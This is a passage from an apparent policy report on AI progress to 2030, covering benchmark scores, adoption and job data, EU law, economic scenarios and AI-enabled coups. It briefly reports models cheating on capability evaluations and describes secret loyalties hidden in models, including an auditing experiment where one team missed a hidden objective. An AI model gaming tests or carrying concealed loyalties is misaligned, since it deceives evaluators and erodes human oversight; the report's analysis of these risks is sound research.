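| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Each of the three ways of handling cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the numbers robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

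Tests of an AI model's capabilities also depend on its alignment, because a capable model may try to get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got two scores on ARC-AGI-3 without any suggestion of cheating. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules and goals a player has to discover by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, gave the best AI model a score of about 0.5%.

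In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the environment and manages what it sees. The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The higher one comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model can consider at once. Over a long series of actions, a model has to keep track of what it has learned about the rules, so help with context could plausibly make up for much of a weakness in memory.

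The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing Astra with another model. The 99.9% is more informative about what people can do with Astra, because they can use the extra software too. Neither score measures how well Astra would cope with an unfamiliar situation outside a game.

### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

On software tasks, AI has already passed the Progress Stalls scenario. That scenario allows a horizon of four hours in 2030, and even the lower end of the interval for Sol's lowest estimate is five hours. Progress could still stall later, since Hobbs and colleagues accept that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

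The pace is harder to judge because METR has changed its tasks. GPT-5's horizon was originally 137 minutes, which would have grown to about six and a half hours by June 2026 if it doubled every seven months. Sol's 11.3 hours looks well ahead of that. But on the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, before a later correction. The same pace would turn that into about ten hours, so Sol's lowest estimate is roughly in line with Progress Continues. Mythos Preview was further ahead. If its horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubled every seven months, then in early 2027 software would pass the 48 hours that Progress Slows allows for 2030.

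AI has improved even faster at mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues noted that AI solved 2% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark in 2024 and 20% in 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% that September on a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

AI models' judgment lags behind their skill at tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), posted on November 20, updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other,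 models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has an automatic check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

The systems of late 2026 therefore don't fit any one column of the OECD table. They are at least on the Progress Continues path in software, and further along in mathematics. The evidence on judgment is closer to Progress Slows, in which people still have to define the tasks and review the important decisions. These tests don't measure physical abilities. The placement is also rough, because the indicators measure broad abilities and none of these benchmarks corresponds to a single indicator.

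### What software tasks cannot show

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's job for a day. METR's human times come from skilled people who were new to each task, and an employee who knew the project might finish much sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to specify. When METR judged AI's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

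Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues built their projections from figures in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The longest horizon was 741 minutes, for answering advanced science questions. That is more than 400 times the shortest, which was 1.8 minutes, for using a computer and for controlling a simulated robot arm. Driving started at 93 minutes but was doubling only every 20 months. A government that used the software horizon to plan for driverless lorries would expect them far too soon.

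The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that it handles much shorter tasks there than METR's chart suggests, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart implied. This is better evidence about everyday work than any benchmark, but the sample isn't neutral either. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, and if they give better models messier work, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve. Naam's data are a good reason not to read METR's horizons as a measure of jobs. They are a weaker reason to think that AI has stopped getting better. (Whether AI is speeding up its own development is a separate measurement, which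 METR made at Anthropic in October 2026, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to omit most of the evidence it found most informative.)

### Has AGI arrived?

Before Astra existed, some researchers thought AI had human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, argues that general intelligence requires breadth and depth but not perfection, and that machines need not be good at everything, since no person is.

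Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 revived the argument. OpenAI said the model had saturated the benchmark, while the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, disputed that Astra was AGI.

Part of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Morris and colleagues' "competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and a reasonable person could believe that the best systems of late 2026 do. OpenAI's goal is a system that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, which is harder to establish from tests that leave out most of what happens in a job. Under Tegmark's definition, AGI must be at least as good as people at every cognitive task. AGI in that sense had not arrived by November 2026,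 because people still appeared to be better at scoring philosophical arguments.

The rest of the dispute is about facts, mainly whether AI can learn on the job and exercise judgment when nobody can check the answer. An employer or a minister who knew the answers to those questions would know most of what they need to know, whether or not the system is called AGI. For example, a hospital that wants AI to coordinate its night shift has to find out whether the system will remember at 4 a.m. what a nurse told it at midnight, even if everyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

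## Which questions matter if progress slows?

AI would keep changing society even if its capabilities stopped improving. Firms, public bodies and households use only part of what existing systems can do, and they would go on finding new uses for years. Most of the questions that matter if progress slows are about how people use AI, and courts and regulators have already begun to answer some of them.

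### How far AI has spread

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 17.3% said yes in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. If the share kept rising at that pace, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2029.

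The series is short because the Bureau keeps changing the question. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, which gave much lower figures. In October 2026, an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many businesses.

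Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on the survey method. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use it more. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

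All these figures come from a period when AI was improving, so they can't show directly what would happen if it stopped improving, but there is some indirect evidence. The firms in the Census Bureau paper expected the share using AI to reach 22% within six months, and by late July it had. They seem to have been carrying out existing plans, though they may have been counting on better models. Some organizations are also years behind the technology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI that diagnoses patients as accurately as people do in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and the training of doctors.

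In private life, people often use AI without trusting it. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that 35% of American households were using it to find information in June 2025, while only 14% of people trusted that information.

### Is AI already costing young people jobs?

The best-known evidence on employment comes from payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers each month. Using these records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to June 2026, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

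Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that employment in the exposed group is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed group, so it doesn't mean that one in five of the exposed jobs disappeared. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had.

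Iscenko and Millet (2026) attribute the employment gap for young workers to the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring, and people looking for their first job are among the first affected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, that the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and the decline occurs mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

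Interest rates therefore look like a weaker explanation than they did a year ago, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Education is the hardest of these problems to resolve because, if exposed occupations employ more graduates, AI would produce a similar pattern to anything else that hurt graduates.

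If progress slows, it matters a great deal whether interest rates or AI caused the gap in hiring between junior and experienced workers. If interest rates did, a government can wait for cheaper borrowing to revive hiring. If AI did, the gap could keep widening even without new models, because many firms have yet to adopt the existing ones. Subsidizing junior jobs would then make sense even for employers who need only experienced staff, because experienced staff begin in junior jobs.

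### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for gradual change in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities improve quickly, as happened with electricity.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's slides of the same title illustrate this with software. Large language models are an invention. Designing a code editor that uses one, and making it reliable, is innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to write simple apps, and continues as people and organizations change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, and benchmarks measure only invention. Electric power, for example, diffused slowly. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little.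 The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

This view puts more of the control over AI outside the model. A language model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defense in email filters and browsers. Likewise, a hospital or a power company need not wait for a developer to perfect an AI system before deciding what the system may do. AI can be "normal" and still need regulation, and a review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

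Narayanan and Kapoor recommend addressing catastrophic risks through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They develop this idea in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that restricting who can have powerful AI depends on a single chokepoint, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing a hospital's software would help regardless of who built the model.

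Slow adoption protects workers because organizations take years to change, but an attacker can use AI to do harm without reorganizing a company first. Slow adoption therefore offers little reassurance about misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat separately from jobs.

### The reply from those who expect faster change

Diffusion is slow largely because people have to adapt, and sufficiently capable AI could do the adapting for them. This is the most serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A system that learned as well as the best humans could pick up a firm's procedures as a new employee does. After automating one task, it could move on to the next before a displaced worker had retrained. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research as soon as they have it, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it.

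*AI 2027*, another widely read work of April 2025, describes such a course, in which AI automates AI research and then quickly becomes superintelligent. Later that year, three of its authors published an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as they can but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

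Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the three *AI 2027* authors about whether strong AGI will come so soon. The three gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. They admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement by AI would make this more likely.

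Benchmark scores won't settle the disagreement. Both sides thought AI might match or beat the best people on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028, and Astra's higher score came close to the maximum in September 2026. Both also said they would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They already agree on many policies, including independent audits of the most advanced developers, protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. People can work on the questions below whether they think strong AGI is five or fifty years away, although those who expect it in five have less time.

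### Errors and discrimination

Whoever has to pay for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. If the developer pays, it will test more and may refuse risky customers. If the business using the system pays, it is more likely to have a person check the output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and made the airline pay.

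Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a declaration based on the same principle. The declaration calls for banning legal personhood for AI and holding technology executives criminally liable when their products cause serious harm. Personhood would matter even for quite limited systems, because a company could try to shift blame to software that has no money.

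Discrimination raises a similar problem, since the organization that makes a decision often buys the software from someone else. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a rejected job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software helps employers screen candidates. If only employers are liable, thousands of them have to audit a product they may not be able to inspect. If the supplier is liable too, one good audit could protect everyone. Supplier liability would matter most to someone the same program has rejected for dozens of jobs.

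### Weapons, misuse and companions

An autonomous weapon doesn't need human-level AI. Software that can recognize a tank is enough to let a drone choose its own target. Armed forces have to decide whether a person must approve each attack, and therefore which weapons they can buy. A drone that needs approval can't attack if the enemy jams its radio link, which is a strong reason to remove the human. But without a human, the software can repeat a mistake about one vehicle on a hundred others. A 2012 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but didn't say how much was appropriate. Slower progress would make the question of human approval more pressing if armies used the weapons anyway, because the software would keep making the same errors.

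A slowdown would change the best policy most on human misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their later essay, argues that AI's abilities can surprise even its developers, and that governments may therefore have to keep some products off the market. If abilities stop advancing, there are fewer surprises to fear, and restrictions achieve less because downloadable models have time to catch up, as they do in the British Open Frontier scenario. The case for resilience is therefore strongest if progress slows. Defenders would know what they had to defend against and could use the same tools as the attackers. They have already benefited in this way from programs that find software flaws automatically, which have long outperformed unaided humans.

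Governments still have to pay for resilience and coordinate many organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor call America's record on this underwhelming, which is a good reason to doubt that schools and small hospitals would be ready in time.

AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, are already good enough for some users to depend on. If heavy use makes people lonelier, a company should limit it, even though it loses money. But if lonely people simply use companions more, a limit could take away a comfort and leave them no better off. A California law in force since January 2026 sets rules that do not depend on which is true. It requires companies to make clear that a companion is artificial when users might think otherwise, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children to take breaks.

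### Dependence on a few companies

Slower progress could weaken the leading AI companies, because rivals could catch up more easily. Their customers might not benefit much, though. A bank that has built its fraud checks around one supplier's model would find it expensive to switch, even if a dozen others were just as good. Competition authorities would then have more reason to examine contracts and switching costs than to ask who has the best model.

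Britain's Financial Policy Committee already considers the concentration of AI suppliers a concern for the whole financial system. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that financial firms need to know which of their fallbacks would work. A manual process won't work as a fallback if nobody on the staff remembers how to do it.

A fall in AI investment would test those fallbacks, because suppliers might raise prices or close. Such a fall is one of the likelier results of a slowdown, since investors have paid for growth that might not come. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, a useful but modest gain. How far the damage spread would depend on who had lent the money. Shareholders bore much of the loss when the dot-com boom ended in 2000, but in 2008 losses at banks cut off credit to businesses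 that had nothing to do with the housing market. A financial regulator therefore needs to know, preferably before a crash, how much of the spending on data centers relies on debt. The technology would survive a crash, as the internet did, and models that people had already downloaded would keep working.

### What European law already requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases most of its duties on what people use AI for. In 2026, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed many of these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

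| Use | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring, harmful manipulation, reading emotions at work or school | Prohibited, with some exceptions | February 2025 |
| Chatbots | People must know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |
| Generating nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Prohibited | December 2026 |
| Hiring, credit scoring, welfare, education, policing | Risk management, checks for bias, records and human oversight | December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
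| Safety functions in products such as medical devices and lifts | The same duties | August 2028, instead of August 2027 |

The mortgage software in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example counts as credit scoring. Its developer will have to check the training data for bias and may, under strict conditions, use sensitive information such as ethnic origin to find it. The bank will have to assign a competent person to oversee the system. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has to rely on data protection law and older laws against discrimination.

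The AI Act does not cover every question in this branch. It excludes military uses, which leaves autonomous weapons to governments and treaties. Other laws determine who must compensate a victim. The Act also sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

The delay could matter for longer than the new dates suggest. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. If AI keeps improving, companies will replace or redesign their software, and the exemption will soon matter less. But if progress stalls, a bank could buy its mortgage software in 2027, see no reason to change it, and still be using it in 2035 without any of these safeguards.

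## What if AI can do most cognitive work?

If AI could do most of the work people now do at desks, the economy would probably grow faster, and much of the debate would be about who gets the extra income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this in the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published the paper in September 2026 with an online tool for entering your own assumptions.

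### One job in the model

Korinek and colleagues treat every job as a bundle of tasks. AI can augment a task, so that a person does it faster, or automate it, so that a machine does it alone. It can also create new tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to their model for general readers, gives the example of a nurse. AI might help her draft discharge instructions, take over charting vital signs, and give her the new task of reviewing care plans it proposes, but it can't bathe a patient.

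The equations divide workers into a cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office jobs, 62.4% of employment) and everyone else, rather than following single occupations. AI directly affects only the cognitive group. Nurses are hard to place because the paper lists healthcare practitioners in the cognitive group but also mentions nursing as a job that a displaced software engineer might move into. Lawyers are a clearer case, assuming AI affects them as much as it affects the average cognitive worker.

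Suppose a law firm has 1,000 hours of work to do in 2030 in the "substantial" scenario, the middle of the paper's three.

- AI can do 48% of cognitive work, or about 481 of those hours.
- People use it for 40% of what it can do, which is 192 hours.
- AI does three quarters of that alone (144 hours) and helps a lawyer with the rest (48 hours).
- One new task appears for every four that AI automates, which adds 36 hours.

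With AI's help, a task that took an hour takes 38 minutes. Clients order more advice because it is cheaper, but not enough to fill the time saved, so the 48 hours shrink to about 38. Adding the new tasks and the 808 hours that AI doesn't affect gives the lawyers 882 hours of work. AI also makes the whole economy richer, so people buy more of everything, including legal advice. That raises the total by about 8%, to 952 hours. AI is involved in 19% of the original work, but only about 5% of the lawyers have to find something else to do.

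The effect on the whole economy's productivity follows from a short formula:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

Here *m* is the share of all work that AI can do (0.30), *d* is the share of that work people use it for (0.40), and *a* is the gain per task (0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or 57% more output per hour). The 0.6 is labor's share of income, the part of the economy's income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of buildings, machines and software. The result is about 3%. GDP rises by more, mainly because businesses also invest in more machines and computers.

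A second formula gives the change in labor's share, again on a logarithmic scale:

−(1 − *ρ*)*ψmd* + ½*ψmda* − ⅓*r*

Here *ψ* (0.75) is the share of AI's work that it does alone, *ρ* (0.25) is the number of new tasks per automated task, and *r* (0.045) is the rise in the price of using capital. The first term is by far the largest. It is large because when a machine takes over a task, the machine's owner gets the whole wage for that task, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. The second term partly offsets the first, because the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck and buyers spend relatively more on them. The third term is what owners gain while machines are scarce. The three terms sum to −0.062, which lowers labor's share from 60% to about 56%.

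### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios differ in what AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it does alone and how easy it is for displaced workers to find other jobs. This table compares GDP, wages and capital income with their levels in the same economy without AI.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work AI can do | 32% | 48% | 80% |
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
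| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Capital owners' income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, wages in the model grow by about 1.7% a year, so a cognitive worker in the substantial scenario still earns more in 2030 than in 2026. Anthropic's guide describes these wages as not rising, which is too strong. Cognitive workers' wages end up slightly below their 2026 level only in the extreme scenario.

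According to the guide, the economy in the extreme scenario also grows 15% a year and doubles every 4.5 years. At 15% compounded annually, doubling would take almost five years. The mismatch arises because the paper measures growth in logarithms. Its figure of 15.4 corresponds to ordinary annual growth of 16.6%, which does double the economy in 4.5 years (0.693 / 0.154). However, the scenario reaches this pace only in its last year.

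Unemployment rises because changing occupations takes time. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* reports that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme scenario and that fewer than half of them find new ones. Whether workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly employers cut wages. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would earn 42% less than without AI, but their unemployment rate would be slightly lower than usual. If wages adjusted very slowly, those still employed would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. A government that protected pay in this scenario would therefore help workers who kept their jobs, partly at the expense of those who lost them.

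Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. They then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. The paper measured people's expectations of AI with a list of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. By this measure, the median cognitive worker expected AI to be capable of 71% of knowledge work by 2030. But when workers estimated how much of their own working time went on tasks that AI would do as well as they could, their median answer was 27%. That would put AI's reach below even the modest scenario's 32%.

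### From raising growth to sharing it

Workers get about a fifth of the additional income in the modest scenario, a tenth in the substantial one and a hundredth in the extreme one. These fractions come from multiplying the changes in labor income by labor's original 60% share. In the extreme scenario, labor's 45.2% of a much larger economy is almost exactly what workers would have earned without AI, so nearly all the growth goes to the owners of capital.

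Which question matters depends on the scenario. In the modest scenario, a finance minister who wants people to be better off can still concentrate on growth, and ask how to help hospitals and small firms use AI well. In the extreme scenario, growth is already faster than it has ever been in a large economy, and another percentage point would do little for a laid-off accountant, so the question that matters is whether any of the money reaches her.

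Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9% of GDP to cognitive workers, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore their income to what it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR that such growth would give governments options that are unimaginable today. But a tax on wages would bring in hardly any more than it would without AI, so the government would have to tax capital to raise the extra money. That would be harder for a country that buys its AI from American companies, because many of the owners would be abroad.

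If automation is less impressive, there may not be enough money to compensate workers. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI takes over tasks as aggressively as in the extreme scenario, but only as many tasks as in the substantial one and with the same modest gain on each. If capital is also slow to expand, GDP rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain. The gains from mediocre automation would therefore be harder to share, because workers lose the whole wage for an automated task however well the machine does it, but a mediocre machine produces less to redistribute. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) proposes a similar stress test of whether broad transfers would be affordable if AI automated only what it can automate today and no new tasks appeared.

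### What if machines can do everything?

Average wages rise in all three Anthropic scenarios, but an earlier model by one of the same economists shows how wages could collapse. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do more demanding tasks every year.

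Workers earn more than equivalent machines as long as labor is scarcer than capital. If *Φ* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labor, the condition is

*K* / *L* > *Φ* / (1 − *Φ*)

In an economy with ten units of capital for each unit of labor, when machines can do 80% of the tasks, each of those tasks gets 12.5 units of capital and each remaining task gets 5 units of labor, so labor is scarce and well paid. At 91%, both kinds of task get about 11 units, and a unit of labor is worth no more than a unit of capital. Wages can fall abruptly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, they rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%.

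Wages depend on a race between automation, which makes labor less scarce, and investment, which makes it scarcer. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, machines can never do some tasks, and wages rise forever. In their two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and five in the other. Output grows much faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In a fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, so wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up. A government would need to support people through a decade or so of low wages in the fourth scenario, and to replace wages permanently in the AGI scenarios.

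The Anthropic model stays well below this threshold because it leaves out robots. Even in the extreme scenario, AI automates only about 27% of the work people did before, and electricians and carers remain in demand. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) likewise finds that workers move to essential tasks and earn well as long as some of those tasks need people, but that the human share of the economy gradually vanishes with fully transformative AI.

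Wages need not fall if workers' share of output does. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek, concludes that wages could rise or fall if machines could do all production, because a much smaller share of a much larger output might still be a larger amount. The outcome depends partly on whether land and minerals run short. Society could also keep some jobs for people even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

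### How believable are the numbers?

Leaving out robots matters most for the projected wages of other workers. Their 33.6% gain in the extreme scenario depends on machines being unable to wire a house or care for a patient. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as the main reason for stopping at 2030. That limit is sensible, but it makes the table a poor guide to choosing a forty-year career.

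The model also ignores demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, notes that people who lose their jobs usually spend less, which costs other people their jobs. According to the paper, the model can't reproduce this effect. Its unemployment figure for the extreme scenario is therefore probably too low, unless spending on data centers, which the model also leaves out, offsets the lost consumer spending.

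The paper's scenarios also leave out government policy, as the British scenarios do. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, answers in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that its scenarios are "not predetermined" and are meant to help people plan.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt that growth will reach double digits in the next decade. By their calculation, the prediction that people will be ten times richer in 15 years implies growth of 16.6% a year, and a world 100 times richer in 30 years. The extreme scenario ends with the same growth rate. According to Nolan, Moll thinks five things would all have to go right. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the new output. The world would also have to avoid a major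 cyber incident that destroyed trust and investment, and AI would have to start improving itself through automated research.

The first of these conditions looks especially demanding. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 10% of the work it can do in mid-2026 and for 60% of a much larger amount in early 2030. The share of American firms using AI at all rose by only about seven percentage points in the year to October 2026. Some economists who read a draft of the paper called the extreme scenario a thought experiment, which seems fair for 2030. Others thought that the modest scenario understated what AI was already doing, or that the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek and colleagues reply that they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios and that none of the three can yet be ruled out. The question of how to share the income would be the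 same if the extreme scenario arrived in 2040 instead.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in how people see the technology's economic effects. It may benefit if investors expect AI to transform the economy, and it may also want to reassure the public about jobs. Its paper measures AI's current reach partly from the use of Anthropic's own product. The paper states that the views are its authors' own, and it includes the equations, so any bias would have to be in the assumptions.

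Korinek and colleagues make one especially questionable assumption, that capital expands faster than five years of ordinary saving would allow because investors can build data centers quickly with money from around the world. If capital responded a third as strongly, average wages in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. The paper reports this result, but Anthropic's guide for general readers states that average wages rise in all three scenarios.

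### Who could still refuse an order?

Employers pay workers partly because they need them, and rulers have similarly needed people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Members of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Anyone who seizes power needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might need hardly anyone else. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government later buys. Or a few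 people could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, cyberattacks and designing weapons.

AI that is good only at cognitive work would not be enough for every kind of coup. In Korinek and colleagues' model, police officers are among the workers whom AI does not affect. A plotter who needed to occupy a parliament would still have to persuade armed people to do it, unless he had robots or enough autonomous drones. Most surveillance, however, is desk work. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people full time to watch a population of some 16 million. A government with capable AI could watch as many people with far fewer staff, so the need for surveillance staff could stop limiting its power long before the need for soldiers does.

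Sole access to much better AI also seems hard to keep while several companies release similarly capable models within months of each other. A head of state doesn't need that lead, because he already commands the army and the civil service and only has to decide whose orders their new AI systems follow. This makes the first route the most plausible in the near future.

Secret loyalties are harder to assess. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data, did not. An army that buys AI with similarly limited access could also miss a hidden loyalty, especially if whoever put it there tried harder to hide it.

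Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the most powerful capabilities. Better alignment alone won't prevent a coup if it only makes AI do what its user wants, because the user may be planning the coup. But a military AI system that can refuse its commander might also refuse a lawful order, and wider access to AI that is good at cyberattacks gives more people the chance to misuse it. Before armed forces buy such systems, somebody has to decide which orders the systems must refuse and who can change that list.

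### Losing influence without a coup

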